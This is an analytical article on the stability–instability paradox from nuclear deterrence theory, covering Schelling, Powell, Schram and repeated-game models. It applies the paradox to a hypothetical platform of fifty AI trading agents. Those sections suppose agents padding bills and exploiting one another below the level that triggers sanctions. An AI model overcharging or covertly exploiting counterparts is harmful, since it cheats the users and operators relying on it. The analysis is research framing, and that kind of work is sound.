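# The Stability–Instability Paradox Among Mutually Deterred AI Agents

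## The nuclear argument and the question it raises for AI agents

The stability–instability paradox is a claim from the study of nuclear strategy that the safer two rivals are from all-out war with each other, the more they will fight below that level. Western strategists arrived at it during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. The two never went to war directly. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* recounts how they competed through proxy wars and a succession of crises, at great expense and with great loss of life.

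The claim rests on a general puzzle about threats. A punishment terrible enough to prevent a war may be useless against a small theft, because carrying it out would hurt the punisher far more than the theft did. Nuclear weapons are the starkest case, but the puzzle could also arise among AI agents, meaning AI systems that act over many steps towards a goal, using tools and dealing with other agents or people. It would arise if the main thing keeping the agents honest were a severe latent sanction, which is a very damaging punishment, such as permanent exclusion or shutdown, that somebody threatens but normally does not carry out.

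### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterring someone means convincing them that an act would do them more harm than good. Before nuclear weapons, states deterred invasion mostly by having armies that could repel it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in *Deterrence, Defense, and Disengagement* (1962) that nuclear weapons had separated deterrence from defence. A state could now deter an attack with weapons that would do little to defend it if the attack came, because using them would bring about its own destruction. Much of the stability–instability paradox follows from this separation.

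Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. If one state could wipe out its rival's arsenal by surprise, it would have a reason to try, and the rival, knowing this, would have a reason to go first. In the late 1950s, Thomas Schelling thought the main incentive to start a total war might be "the fear of being a poor second for not going first" (quoted in Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*). Many commentators of the time nonetheless took a nuclear stalemate for granted, an assumption Albert Wohlstetter attacked in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A 1959 summary of his argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, defined a deterrent as whatever would be left after the enemy's first blow.

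Strategists call this second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly even after being attacked first. When both rivals have it, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war. In this literature, strategic stability means that no side gains by starting the most destructive kind of conflict. Kurita notes that arms-control experts came to see inaccurate missiles, good only for hitting cities, as helpful to stability and missile defences as a danger to it, because peace depended on each society remaining vulnerable to attack.

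Strategic stability was also a narrow goal. As Kurita stresses, it removed the motive for a panicked first strike. It did nothing to stop a rival from taking a piece of territory by smaller means.

### From Liddell Hart to Jervis

In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart wrote that, to the extent the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, "it increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Krepon, who quotes the passage, says it reflected a widely held view.

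The American government had announced its own answer in January of that year. In a speech reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that local defences could not contain the Communist powers by themselves, because an enemy with abundant manpower might attack wherever it expected to face only manpower. He said the free nations should therefore hold "massive retaliatory power" in reserve and be ready to respond at places and by means of their own choosing. The policy, soon known as massive retaliation, threatened to use the largest weapons against aggression well short of all-out war.

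The doctrine of massive retaliation was in trouble almost at once. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (March 1954) describes a confused public quarrel. Adlai Stevenson had criticised the doctrine and Vice President Nixon had defended it. President Eisenhower denied that it was new, while Dulles maintained, more modestly than before, that it was.

The deeper problem was the growth of the Soviet arsenal. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) explains why it mattered so much in Europe. NATO had fewer than twenty-five effective divisions there in 1955. The Soviet Union had twenty-eight to thirty in Eastern Europe and another sixty to seventy in its own western territory, though later analysts doubted that the real imbalance was so great. The West relied on the nuclear threat to make up the difference. But while the United States might well fight a nuclear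 war for its own homeland, it was unlikely to invite the destruction of its cities to defend France or Germany. In Krepon's account, the Soviets could call the threat as a bluff, and Washington first qualified the doctrine and then shelved it.

People still cite the argument in the form Snyder gave it. In the 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder wrote that the Soviets still had "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity", despite some probability of retaliation. In a 1965 essay, Snyder made this a general relation, in which the more stable the nuclear "balance of terror" is, the less stable the older balance of armies becomes. According to Kurita, Snyder reasoned that if both sides knew that neither could disarm the other in a first strike, they would be less inhibited about starting a conventional war than if the nuclear balance were shaky. They would also be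 less inhibited about using a few nuclear weapons, so Snyder's "lower level" of conflict included limited nuclear use.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, summarized this argument in one sentence in 1984. He wrote, in a line Krepon quotes, that to the extent that the military balance is stable at the level of total nuclear war, it "will become less stable at lower levels of violence".

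### Two reasons inside the argument

The sentence is easy to remember, and it hides the fact that there are two quite different reasons for expecting small aggression.

One possibility is that the aggressor does not believe the threat. It compares the harm that all-out escalation would do to the victim with the small loss the victim has suffered, and concludes that the victim will not escalate. Nuclear weapons then no longer affect its decision. Kurita describes lower-level conflict in this case as close to what it would be if neither side had nuclear weapons, so whoever has the stronger army can use it.

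The other is the victim's fear of escalation. The victim may have milder replies available, such as a counter-raid of the same size, but not use them because any exchange of blows might run out of control. The aggressor benefits from this fear even if it doesn't think escalation is impossible.

Disbelief and fear need opposite conditions. Disbelief protects the aggressor when a small fight is very unlikely to become a nuclear one, but fear restrains the victim only when that outcome is a serious possibility. Kapur found that scholars writing about violence between India and Pakistan, including the 1999 Kargil war, used the term "stability–instability paradox" for both explanations, some crediting the danger of escalation and others its absence. Kapur reserves the term for the version that depends on a low risk of escalation. Most later writers have used it more loosely, so readers may need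 to check which mechanism a writer means.

An aggressor that doubts a threat can still be deterred by it, because a threat can deter without being likely to be carried out. If a small theft gains the aggressor 1 and all-out war would lose it 10,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of war cancels the gain. Kurita attributes this view to what Charles Glaser called the punitive retaliation school, whose members thought that even a slight risk of an unwanted nuclear war would hold back a Soviet army. Jervis lends it support in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), which reports the common claim that all-out retaliation is credible only against an all-out attack, but also stresses that a limited use of force could lead to total war even if neither side wanted it.

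The Cold War does not settle whether the paradox holds. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. The nuclear threat may have deterred conventional attack too, or, as Kurita notes some scholars suspect, Moscow may not have wanted to invade. Kapur offers a third reading, in which the West took the paradox seriously and countered it by deliberately raising the risk that a conventional war would turn nuclear. American troops in Europe served partly as a trip wire, meant to ensure that any invasion would draw in the United States and its nuclear weapons.

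Kurita observes that the aggressor does not want a nuclear war either, so it cannot plausibly threaten one in response to every countermove. A reply that matches the original offence in kind and size is particularly hard to deter. If victims can easily make such replies, the aggressor loses much of its advantage.

### Fifty trading agents

Suppose that fifty AI agents, each working for a different company, buy and sell computing time and data on one platform. Each deals repeatedly with the other forty-nine. Each can permanently refuse to trade with any other, and each can overcharge slightly by padding a bill that the buyer has little chance to check. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) described real groups of AI agents as still fairly rare but already doing tasks that included trading million-dollar assets.

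The agents' interests partly conflict, since all gain from trade but each wants a slightly larger share. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call such settings mixed-motive and expect them to be common even when every agent faithfully serves its user. They warn that handing decisions to more capable agents is far from certain to increase cooperation and could make conflict faster and larger.

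Game theory can show what the fifty agents would do if each pursued its own gain. They are playing a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times and can react to past conduct. Each player has a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it places on the next round relative to the current one. A threat is credible if the player making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

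Suppose honest trade with one partner is worth 10 per round to each side, and δ is 0.95. All future rounds with that partner are then worth 10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 190. If the partner starts to overcharge by 0.2 in every round, a victim that tolerates this still earns 9.8 a round, and its future with that partner is worth 186.2. A victim that ends trade for good earns nothing from the partner. So the threat "cheat me once and I will never deal with you again" is not credible, and a partner that can do the same calculation will keep overcharging. The victim's tolerance threshold is the largest overcharge it would do better to accept than to punish, and it depends on details specified in the formal models.

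The nuclear terms carry over roughly as follows.

| Nuclear rivalry | Fifty trading agents |
|---|---|
| Rival state | Another agent on the platform |
| Top level: all-out nuclear war | A permanent end to trade |
| Severe sanction: nuclear retaliation | Cutting the offender off for good |
| Minor aggression: a border raid or proxy war | Low-level exploitation: repeated small overcharges |
| Second-strike capability | Still being able to cut off an agent that has already cheated or excluded you |

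The nuclear analogy fits AI agents least well when there are many of them. The classic argument concerns two rivals who are stuck with each other, but an agent with forty-nine partners can often replace one. If another seller offers the victim terms worth 9.9 a round, switching is worth 188.1 over the future, compared with 186.2 for staying, so the threat to leave becomes credible. The paradox therefore requires a severe sanction that also hurts whoever imposes it. This may not be the case in a market with many close substitutes, but it will be in one with a single indispensable supplier. The forty-eight other agents may also watch how a victim responds, so the victim might accept a loss now to seem less exploitable later. The calculation above ignores this effect.

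Sanctions among AI agents also often come from an operator, such as the company that runs the platform. Unlike a nuclear state, an operator can carry out its threat with little loss, since expelling one agent takes away perhaps a fiftieth of its business and the agent cannot expel it in return. Agents might still doubt the threat for other reasons. The operator may not notice small overcharges, or may be unwilling to lose a paying customer over a padded bill. An overcharged agent might also still be afraid to add a surcharge of its own, or even to complain, if the operator tends to suspend both parties to a dispute.

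An operator's rules could also remove the stability the argument starts from. If the platform expelled whichever agent was reported first, reporting would work like a disarming first strike, and each agent would have a reason to report first.

The arithmetic also assumes that the players work out the consequences of their actions and care about them. A language model may instead overcharge because of a habit picked up in training, or deal honestly when cheating would be to its advantage, and the arithmetic would then predict too little cheating or too much.

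Searches in December 2026 found no study that directly tests the paradox among AI agents. Evidence that agents cheat one another in small ways would not confirm it, because they might do that under any system of punishment. A test would have to show that petty exploitation grows as the worst outcome becomes less likely. An experimenter could run the fifty-agent market several times with the same agents and prices, vary the likelihood of mutual exclusion between runs, and count the overcharges. To separate disbelief from fear, the experimenter would also have to give victims a mild way to retaliate, such as a matching surcharge, and see whether they used it.

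## Formal models of two nuclear rivals

Disbelief in the nuclear threat and fear of escalation require opposite conditions, so much depends on how likely a small attack is to end in catastrophe and who can change that likelihood. Game theorists have modeled how this risk affects aggression. In some of their models a safer nuclear balance does encourage more aggression, while in others the danger itself encourages it.

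### A threat that leaves something to chance

When both rivals have a second-strike capability, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the two rivals' threats do not then cancel out.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, found a way around the problem. A state can threaten to start something that might end in all-out war whether or not anyone chooses it, instead of threatening to choose such a war itself. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and explained it with two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. The threat is more impressive if the first person starts rocking the boat so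 that it may tip over. Merely announcing that there is now a risk of drowning achieves nothing; the person has to actually rock the boat.

A crisis between nuclear powers raises the risk of war even if nobody intends it to. As tension rises, forces go on alert, and a false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic or a misreading of the enemy becomes more likely to set off a war. Fighting a limited war raises the risk further. So in Schelling's account, a state that threatens limited war is threatening both the direct loss of lives, money and territory and a higher chance of general war for both sides. This changed the meaning of the "trip wire" of American troops in Europe. Schelling pictured several wires in a row, any of which might or might not set off a general war when crossed. The further the invader went, the greater the danger each day.

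Threatening a risk of war is more practical than threatening certain war. If a state promises all-out war and its enemy goes ahead anyway, the state must either fight a war that would destroy it or show that it was bluffing. If it promises a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95 percent chance of avoiding war. An aggressor who escapes war this way does not learn that the threat was empty. Schelling compared such an aggressor to someone who survives a turn of Russian roulette and has no reason to think the next turn will be safer.

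The two sides share the risk, however, so whatever reduces it for the defender also reduces it for the aggressor. Schelling came close to stating the stability–instability paradox when he warned that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it".

### The arithmetic of a small attack

Suppose a limited attack wins a prize worth 1 unless it ends in catastrophe, which costs the attacker 999. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of attacking is

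(1 − p) × 1 − p × 999 = 1 − 1000p.

The attack has a positive expected value only if p is below 0.1%. The expected value is −4.0 at p = 0.5% and +0.5 at p = 0.05%.

Now suppose the two rivals start with p at 0.5% and take the advice of arms-control experts. They protect their missiles so that neither fears a first strike, install a hotline, and add checks against unauthorised launches. If these measures lower p to 0.05%, the attack becomes worthwhile because the nuclear level is safer, even though the attacker wants the prize no more than before and a nuclear war would hurt it just as much.

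The 0.1% threshold corresponds to what Powell calls a state's resolve, the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept to prevail. For a prize worth v and a catastrophic loss of L, resolve equals v / (v + L), so it rises with the value of the prize and falls with the size of the loss. Anything that reduces the expected loss from a launch therefore encourages the attack. If a missile defence would stop half of all strikes, the attacker in the example could tolerate a 0.2% chance of a launch. Powell applied similar reasoning to the missile shield that the United States ordered in 2002, and concluded that unless it was extremely effective, it would probably make a nuclear strike on the country more likely. This is because the government would press its interests harder in a crisis, even if it judged the shield's quality correctly.

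The example leaves out the victim, who can also raise the shared risk. Powell describes a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side reluctantly raises that risk until one finds it intolerable and backs down. If it is clear which side has the greater resolve, the other never starts a contest, because it knows it would lose. Crises occur only when the balance of resolve is uncertain.

This weakens the argument from the arithmetic. Suppose the victim would accept a 0.3% risk to keep the prize, the attacker would accept only 0.1% to take it, and both know this. Cutting the background risk from 0.5% to 0.05% then need not invite an attack, because the victim could respond by raising the risk back above 0.1%. Extra safety would make the attack worthwhile only if it also removed the victim's means of raising the risk, or if the attacker doubted that the victim would use them.

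### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

The example allows only one size of attack. A real attacker can send a company or an army, and the army is more likely both to win and to start an escalation that nobody can stop. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds this trade-off to the brinkmanship model, where the balance of military strength had previously played almost no part. The challenger decides how much military power to use. The defender can directly adjust the nuclear risk of a conventional war without changing its own chance of winning on the battlefield.

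One main result is that the challenger uses less power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. Another, on the stability–instability paradox, is that a less stable strategic balance makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low levels. In this model, the balance is less stable when extra power increases risk more sharply.

Powell's 2015 article presents this as a formal version of the stability–instability paradox, but it seems to contradict Snyder and Jervis, who expected trouble at lower levels when the nuclear balance was *more* stable. A calculation much simpler than Powell's shows how both could be right. Let an attack of size s win a prize worth s, and let its probability of ending in catastrophe be k × s², where a larger k means a less stable balance. An attack a tenth as large then carries a hundredth of the risk. If a catastrophe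 is a loss of 1000, the expected value of an attack is roughly s − 1000ks², which is greatest when s = 1/(2000k).

| Nuclear balance | Risk of a full-size attack (s = 1) | Value of a full-size attack | Most profitable size | Value at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | 0.05% | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Less stable | 0.5% | −4.0 | 0.1 | +0.05 |

The attacker makes a small attack instead of a large one when the nuclear balance is less stable, but can risk the large one when it is more stable. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as lower-level conflict. Strategists who worried about Soviet tank armies had reason to fear a very stable nuclear balance, while a less stable one could be worse for those who worry about border raids.

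All of this depends on how fast the risk shrinks as the attack gets smaller. If a tenth of the attack carried a tenth of the risk, the small attack in the less stable world would win 0.1 and expect to lose 0.5, so it would not be worth making. *Threading the Needle* (2025) treats this as partly a question of military capability, arguing that a nuclear-armed adversary will give in to a threat of limited conventional success only if the challenger has a secure second strike and a military option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. Few states will have such an option in every dispute, so the paradox should hold for some rivals and some pieces of territory but not others.

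### Schram's defender, who may decline to fight

In a newer model the danger of nuclear war can protect the aggressor. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, considers a defender and a challenger who both want some asset, though neither wants it enough to start a nuclear war on purpose. The game has three moves:

1. The defender decides how heavily to arm, which costs money and determines its chance w of winning a conventional war.
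2. The challenger sees this and either leaves the asset alone or challenges for it.
3. If the challenger has challenged, the defender either gives up the asset or fights.

A war can end in victory for either side or in a nuclear exchange that neither intended. Both sides suffer losses for as long as the war lasts.

Schram adds the war's duration to the model. Schram assumes that evenly matched armies fight for longer, and that a longer war gives more opportunities for a false warning, a misread map or an attack on command networks to make one side fear for its arsenal. The war turns nuclear at a rate n and ends conventionally at a rate α / (w(1 − w)), where w is the defender's chance of winning. The conventional rate is lowest when w is one half. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates. With α = 1 and n = 0.03, that chance is about 0.74%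 if the sides are equal and 0.27% if the defender has a 90% chance of winning.

To keep the asset without a war, the defender must be strong enough to satisfy two conditions. It must prefer fighting to giving way, and the challenger must prefer staying at home to fighting. In symbols, w must be at least as large as both

1 − αv_D / (c_D + nN_D) and αv_C / (c_C + nN_C),

where v is the value a side places on the asset, c its running cost of war, and N its loss in a nuclear exchange. The subscripts D and C stand for defender and challenger. As the nuclear danger n rises, the first number goes up and the second goes down. The challenger becomes easier to frighten, and so does the defender.

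As a hypothetical example, let α, both values and both running costs equal 1, let a nuclear exchange cost each side 100, and suppose the defender is stronger, with a 60% chance of winning.

| Nuclear danger n | Defender will fight if w is at least | Challenger stays at home if w is at least | What happens when w = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | War |
| 0.005 | 33% | 67% | War |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% | The challenger stays at home |
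| 0.03 | 75% | 25% | The challenger takes the asset and nobody fights |

In this model, a small nuclear risk prevents the war. A larger risk makes the stronger defender unwilling to fight, so the weaker challenger can take what it wants. The challenger also wants to avoid nuclear war, but it faces no risk of one because the risk arises only if the two sides fight, and it knows the defender won't. Kapur's other explanation of small aggression, the victim's fear of escalation, works the same way.

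The defender could prevent this by arming until it had a 75% chance of winning. In Schram's model, it will do so if the asset is worth the expense. Otherwise, an increase in nuclear danger can lead a defender that had been deterring its rival to concede instead.

Whether nuclear danger helps or hurts deterrence depends on the stakes. If both sides value the asset highly, as in Schram's example of West Germany, the defender would fight anyway, and nuclear danger helps to discourage the challenger. If both sides value it little, the main problem is usually the defender's reluctance to fight, which nuclear danger makes worse. This could describe many Cold War disputes outside Europe. It may also help to explain why the United States did not use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam, because the added danger would have required still more conventional troops to make the war worth continuing. If minor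 aggression mostly concerns things that neither side values much, Schram's model gives more reason to expect it where the nuclear balance is dangerous than where it is safe.

In this model, wars always become less common as n rises, which gives some support to the idea of a "nuclear peace". But peace can mean either that the challenger never made a challenge or that the defender gave way, and a count of wars doesn't distinguish the two.

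The paradox can also fail because greater nuclear danger can lead states to use more force. According to Schram, states in Powell's 2015 model always respond to such danger by using less, but in Schram's model they sometimes use more, because overwhelming force ends the conflict before anything can go wrong. Schram's example is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when some 30,000 troops crushed the revolution in about eight days. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that everything had happened so quickly that perhaps they had no time. The episode is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, since, as Schram acknowledges, governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

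Several of these results depend on assumptions that someone could reasonably reject. A heavy opening blow might itself cause panic and escalation, but Schram leaves that possibility to later research. The model lets only the defender arm, and Schram notes that letting the challenger arm as well would sometimes undermine the results. Schram also leaves for later the "grey zone", where rivals use limited means against targets of little value and where the paradox matters most. All the main results still hold when the challenger does not know how much the defender cares.

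### How much risk has to remain

Critics see a central tension in the paradox, since even a slight risk of escalation should deter small aggression as well as large. Schelling suggested that this risk might already be deterring minor Soviet aggression. In his view, people who doubted that massive retaliation could do so, and who wondered why the Soviet Union had not caused more trouble, had overlooked the possibility that a crisis might trigger a war nobody had decided on.

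The paradox in its classic form therefore needs a leftover risk close to zero, and the smaller the prize, the lower the risk must be. The limit was 0.1% for a prize worth 1, and it is 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000, for a prize worth 0.01. A defender of the paradox can reply that a border raid is that safe. No one can check, because no small attack has ever led to a nuclear war, and in any case a government acts on its own guess about the risk.

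Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) avoids the contradiction by treating the stability–instability paradox and brinkmanship as models of different kinds of crisis. Which one applies depends on whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and on how far leaders can control escalation. The paradox applies to crises that leaders can control. This division is sensible, but a crisis may change from one kind to the other. Schelling advised the side losing a limited war to keep the risk of all-out war moderate and above zero, which means deliberately making a controllable crisis less controllable. An aggressor that relies on control therefore has to consider whether its victim will undermine it.

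It is also unclear where the chance comes from. Zagare, in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, points out that Schelling and others never specified precisely how things might get out of control. In some models, an impersonal force called "Nature" starts the war regardless of anyone's wishes. Schram's list of accidents and the research on command systems that Powell cites help explain how this could happen, but the modeller still sets n by assumption. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that human emotions add a kind of chance that the rational theory does not predict. If they are right, p may change during a crisis with the mood of the people in charge, and an attacker who calculated it beforehand could be badly wrong.

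The same calculation applies, by analogy only, to the fifty trading agents, for whom future honest trade with one partner was worth 190. An agent that padded a single bill by 0.2 would lose on average if this carried more than about a 0.1% chance of ending that trade permanently. A fraud filter that occasionally and unpredictably bans an account for a padded bill might create that risk, which would let the operator deter petty cheating without ever deciding to punish it severely. But if the operator tends to suspend both parties whenever one complains, the victim also bears the risk. The overcharged agent is then in the position of Schram's defender, and overcharging becomes safer as complaining becomes more dangerous.

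Neither Powell's 2015 model nor Schram's includes repeated play, so the game ends when a defender gives way and loses the asset. In reality, the same challenger may return with a slightly larger demand, and other potential challengers will have seen the defender give way. A defender who expects this has a reason to fight for an asset that would not be worth fighting for on its own.

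## Repeated-game models of many agents and one severe sanction

Repeated-game models can show how much a defender loses by giving in to a challenger who will return, and therefore how much minor exploitation the defender will tolerate when its only sanction is severe.

### The tolerance threshold

Suppose agent A takes an amount s from agent B in every round. B has a single sanction, which removes A for good and costs B a one-off amount K, such as the fee for breaking a contract. B cannot recover what A has already taken, so it considers only the rounds to come. If it does nothing, its future losses, discounted as before, add up to

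sδ + sδ² + sδ³ + … = sδ / (1 − δ).

B removes A only if this sum exceeds K. B's tolerance threshold is therefore

s* = K(1 − δ) / δ.

If K is 9 and δ is 0.9, the threshold is 1. If A takes 0.9 a round, B's discounted future losses are 8.1, less than the 9 it would lose by using the sanction, so it tolerates the theft. If A takes 1.1 a round, those losses are 9.9, so B uses the sanction. An A that knows K and δ can therefore take just under 1 a round forever without triggering the sanction.

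The harm that removal does to A does not appear in the formula. B weighs only its own losses, so its decision is the same whether removal lowers A's payoff by 10 or by 10 million. A harsher sanction therefore doesn't help B against small thefts, and it makes matters worse if B also loses more by using it.

| Cost to B of removing A (K) | Discount factor (δ) | Tolerance threshold (s*) |
|---|---|---|
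| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The second row is the closest this model comes to the stability–instability paradox. B will now hardly ever want to use removal, and the amount of theft it will tolerate has grown tenfold. In the third row, B is more patient and counts 99 rounds' worth of future loss instead of 9, so it tolerates much less theft.

Patience lowers the threshold only when K is a single payment. For the fifty trading agents, K was the value of all future honest trade with the partner being cut off, which was 190 at a δ of 0.95. The formula then gives a threshold of 10, which is everything B earns from that partner in a round. A more patient B would care more about the thefts but also more about the lost trade, and the two effects cancel exactly. A substitute partner would lower the threshold. For example, a rival seller offering 9.9 a round would bring it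 down to 0.1.

*Repeated Games With Intervention* (2011) reports a related effect in a model of users sharing a communications network. When punishing also hurts the punishers, lengthening the punishment beyond a certain point means that only more patient users will carry it out, and permanent removal is the longest possible punishment.

Removal may also not be permanent. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) studies players who can leave one partner and start again with another, which resembles the problem of participants using false names. If A can return under a new name after five rounds, B gives up 9 for only five rounds of relief, and the threshold rises from 1 to about 2.4.

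### One victim and forty-nine partners

Suppose B deals with all forty-nine other agents on the platform, with K at 9 and δ at 0.9 again. If removing one partner doesn't affect how the others behave, each can take just under 1, and B can lose almost 49 a round without having a reason to remove anyone. But if removing one partner would deter the rest from stealing, B should weigh K against the future value of stopping all forty-nine thefts. B then has reason to remove a partner once each takes more than 1/49, or about 0.02, a round.

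The opposite happens when one offender spreads its theft over many victims. If an outside supplier pads a fee paid by all fifty agents, they would gain collectively from removing the supplier once the total overcharge passed 1 a round. But if a single agent must bear the whole 9, it considers only its own fiftieth of the loss, so no agent acts until the total passes 50 a round. Even then, each would prefer that another agent did it.

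So the threshold for a single victim can range from 0.02 to 1, depending on what bystanders learn from a removal. Game theorists first encountered this problem with a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open. Fighting a price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it might scare off later rivals. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share. Everybody knows this, so the last rival would learn nothing from a price war in the nineteenth town, and the chain will share there too. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, follows the argument back to the first town, where the chain also shares. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) calls the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing".

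Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, closed the gap by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. A chain that does not enjoy it will still fight early on, because giving way once would reveal its preferences to every later rival. A rival that enters gains b, a number between 0 and 1, if the chain shares the market, and loses 1 − b if the chain fights. A rival stays out if the chance that the chain enjoys fighting exceeds b raised to the power n, where n is the number of rivals left, including itself.

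If b is one half and the chance is 10%, a rival enters only if three or fewer rivals are left, counting itself, because one half to the fourth power is about 6%. If forty-nine potential thieves arrive one at a time, the first forty-six therefore leave the victim alone. If the chance were 1%, the first forty-three would.

This small doubt has a large effect, but Kreps and Wilson also assume that the chain gains more from keeping one rival out than it loses by fighting one. Theft below the tolerance threshold violates this assumption by definition, because one thief's total future takings are worth less than K. A victim might still fight if removing one thief deterred enough others, as in the calculation with forty-nine partners, but Kreps and Wilson's proof does not cover that case. Among AI agents, a whole model might also acquire a reputation, because its copies are likely to respond alike.

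### When the victim cannot see clearly

So far, B has known exactly how much each partner takes. Padding in a bill is harder to measure because honest prices also vary. Suppose B observes its loss to each partner in each round with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. B removes any partner that appears to have taken more than some cutoff in a round.

| Cutoff | Average time until B removes an honest partner | Average time until B removes a thief taking 1 a round |
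|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 44 rounds | 6 rounds |
| 3 | 741 rounds | 44 rounds |

If B set its cutoff at the tolerance threshold, it would lose almost all its honest partners within a few dozen rounds. A cutoff of 3 keeps most of them but lets a thief continue stealing for 44 rounds.

Keeping records helps because the average of 16 rounds has an error of only 0.25. If B judges partners on that average and removes those above 0.5, an honest partner lasts about 700 rounds and a thief taking 1 a round lasts about 16. Detecting a theft a tenth as large with the same confidence takes a hundred times as many observations, so B would need records of 1,600 rounds to spot a thief taking 0.1 a round as easily.

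Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how self-interested players deal with such errors. Their players are firms in a cartel that restricts output to keep the price up. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all raise output to the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then restrict it again.

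In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would pay. Firms that have all cooperated are therefore punished from time to time. If the price war were permanent, the first spell of weak demand would end the cartel, so a sanction that permanently removes a partner is badly suited to noisy conditions.

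The problem is worse in large groups. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, consider games in which one player's misconduct hardly changes what the others observe, so they cannot make their future conduct depend on it. As the number of players grows, the only equilibria left are those in which each player does approximately what would be best for them if the game were played once. This result fits the padded fee shared by fifty agents. It fits a bill from one agent to another less well, because the whole overcharge falls on one victim, who has good reason to look for it.

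### The objection from optimal punishment

The tolerance threshold depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that if B lets a theft pass, nothing else changes for B. Suppose instead that all the agents expect a lenient victim to be treated worse from then on, and let L be the extra loss per round that B would suffer. B now removes A if (s + L)δ / (1 − δ) exceeds K, so its threshold becomes

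s* = K(1 − δ) / δ − L.

With K at 9 and δ at 0.9, an L of 1 lowers the threshold to zero, so B will remove A for any theft it can detect. On a platform of fifty agents, small thefts are enough to bring L to 1. If B lets A off, the other forty-eight agents each start taking 0.021 a round, for a total of just over 1. They would be willing to do this, and B, having already lost its reputation, would gain nothing by removing them one at a time. B would therefore remove A to prevent these losses, and A, expecting this, does not steal.

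This example rests on a central result of repeated-game theory. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) trace its development in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In the oldest version, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the least the others could force on it, because the others will for ever punish anyone who departs from that outcome as severely as they can. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the others might not want to carry out this punishment. In James Friedman's solution, after any offence everyone permanently reverts to what they would do in a game played only once. This strategy, now known as grim trigger, is credible because nobody can do better by behaving differently while everyone else is refusing to cooperate.

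To support harsher punishments than Friedman's, Fudenberg and Maskin had to give the punishers a reason to inflict them. One way is to punish any player who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on without end. But if future losses count for less than present ones, the penalties may have to grow at each step until no penalty is large enough. For two players, they solved this by having each hold down the other's payoff for a set number of rounds after any offence by either, before both return to normal play. For larger groups, they added rewards for players who had carried out a punishment. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) still uses this device, with a reward phase that compensates punishers for their losses. In the threshold formula, a bonus for punishing works as well as a penalty for leniency, because L is the difference between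 B's future payoff if it punishes and its future payoff if it does not.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, then showed that if self-interested players can sustain an outcome at all, they can sustain it with one fixed punishment for each player. The others impose that punishment after any offence by the player, whatever its size, and restart it if the offender resists. Fifty agents would need fifty-one plans, one for ordinary trade and one for punishing each agent. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, state the condition for such a scheme to hold together. At every point, including during a punishment, the most a player can gain by departing from the plan for one round must not exceed what it loses when its own punishment begins.

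The size of an offence affects only the gain from committing it, so a penalty that deters a theft of 10 will deter a theft of 0.01 even more easily. Abreu writes that with discounting there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". Repeated-game theory therefore gives no general support to the stability–instability paradox, and petty exploitation under a severe sanction is one of many patterns that the same agents could settle into.

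### What the objection takes for granted

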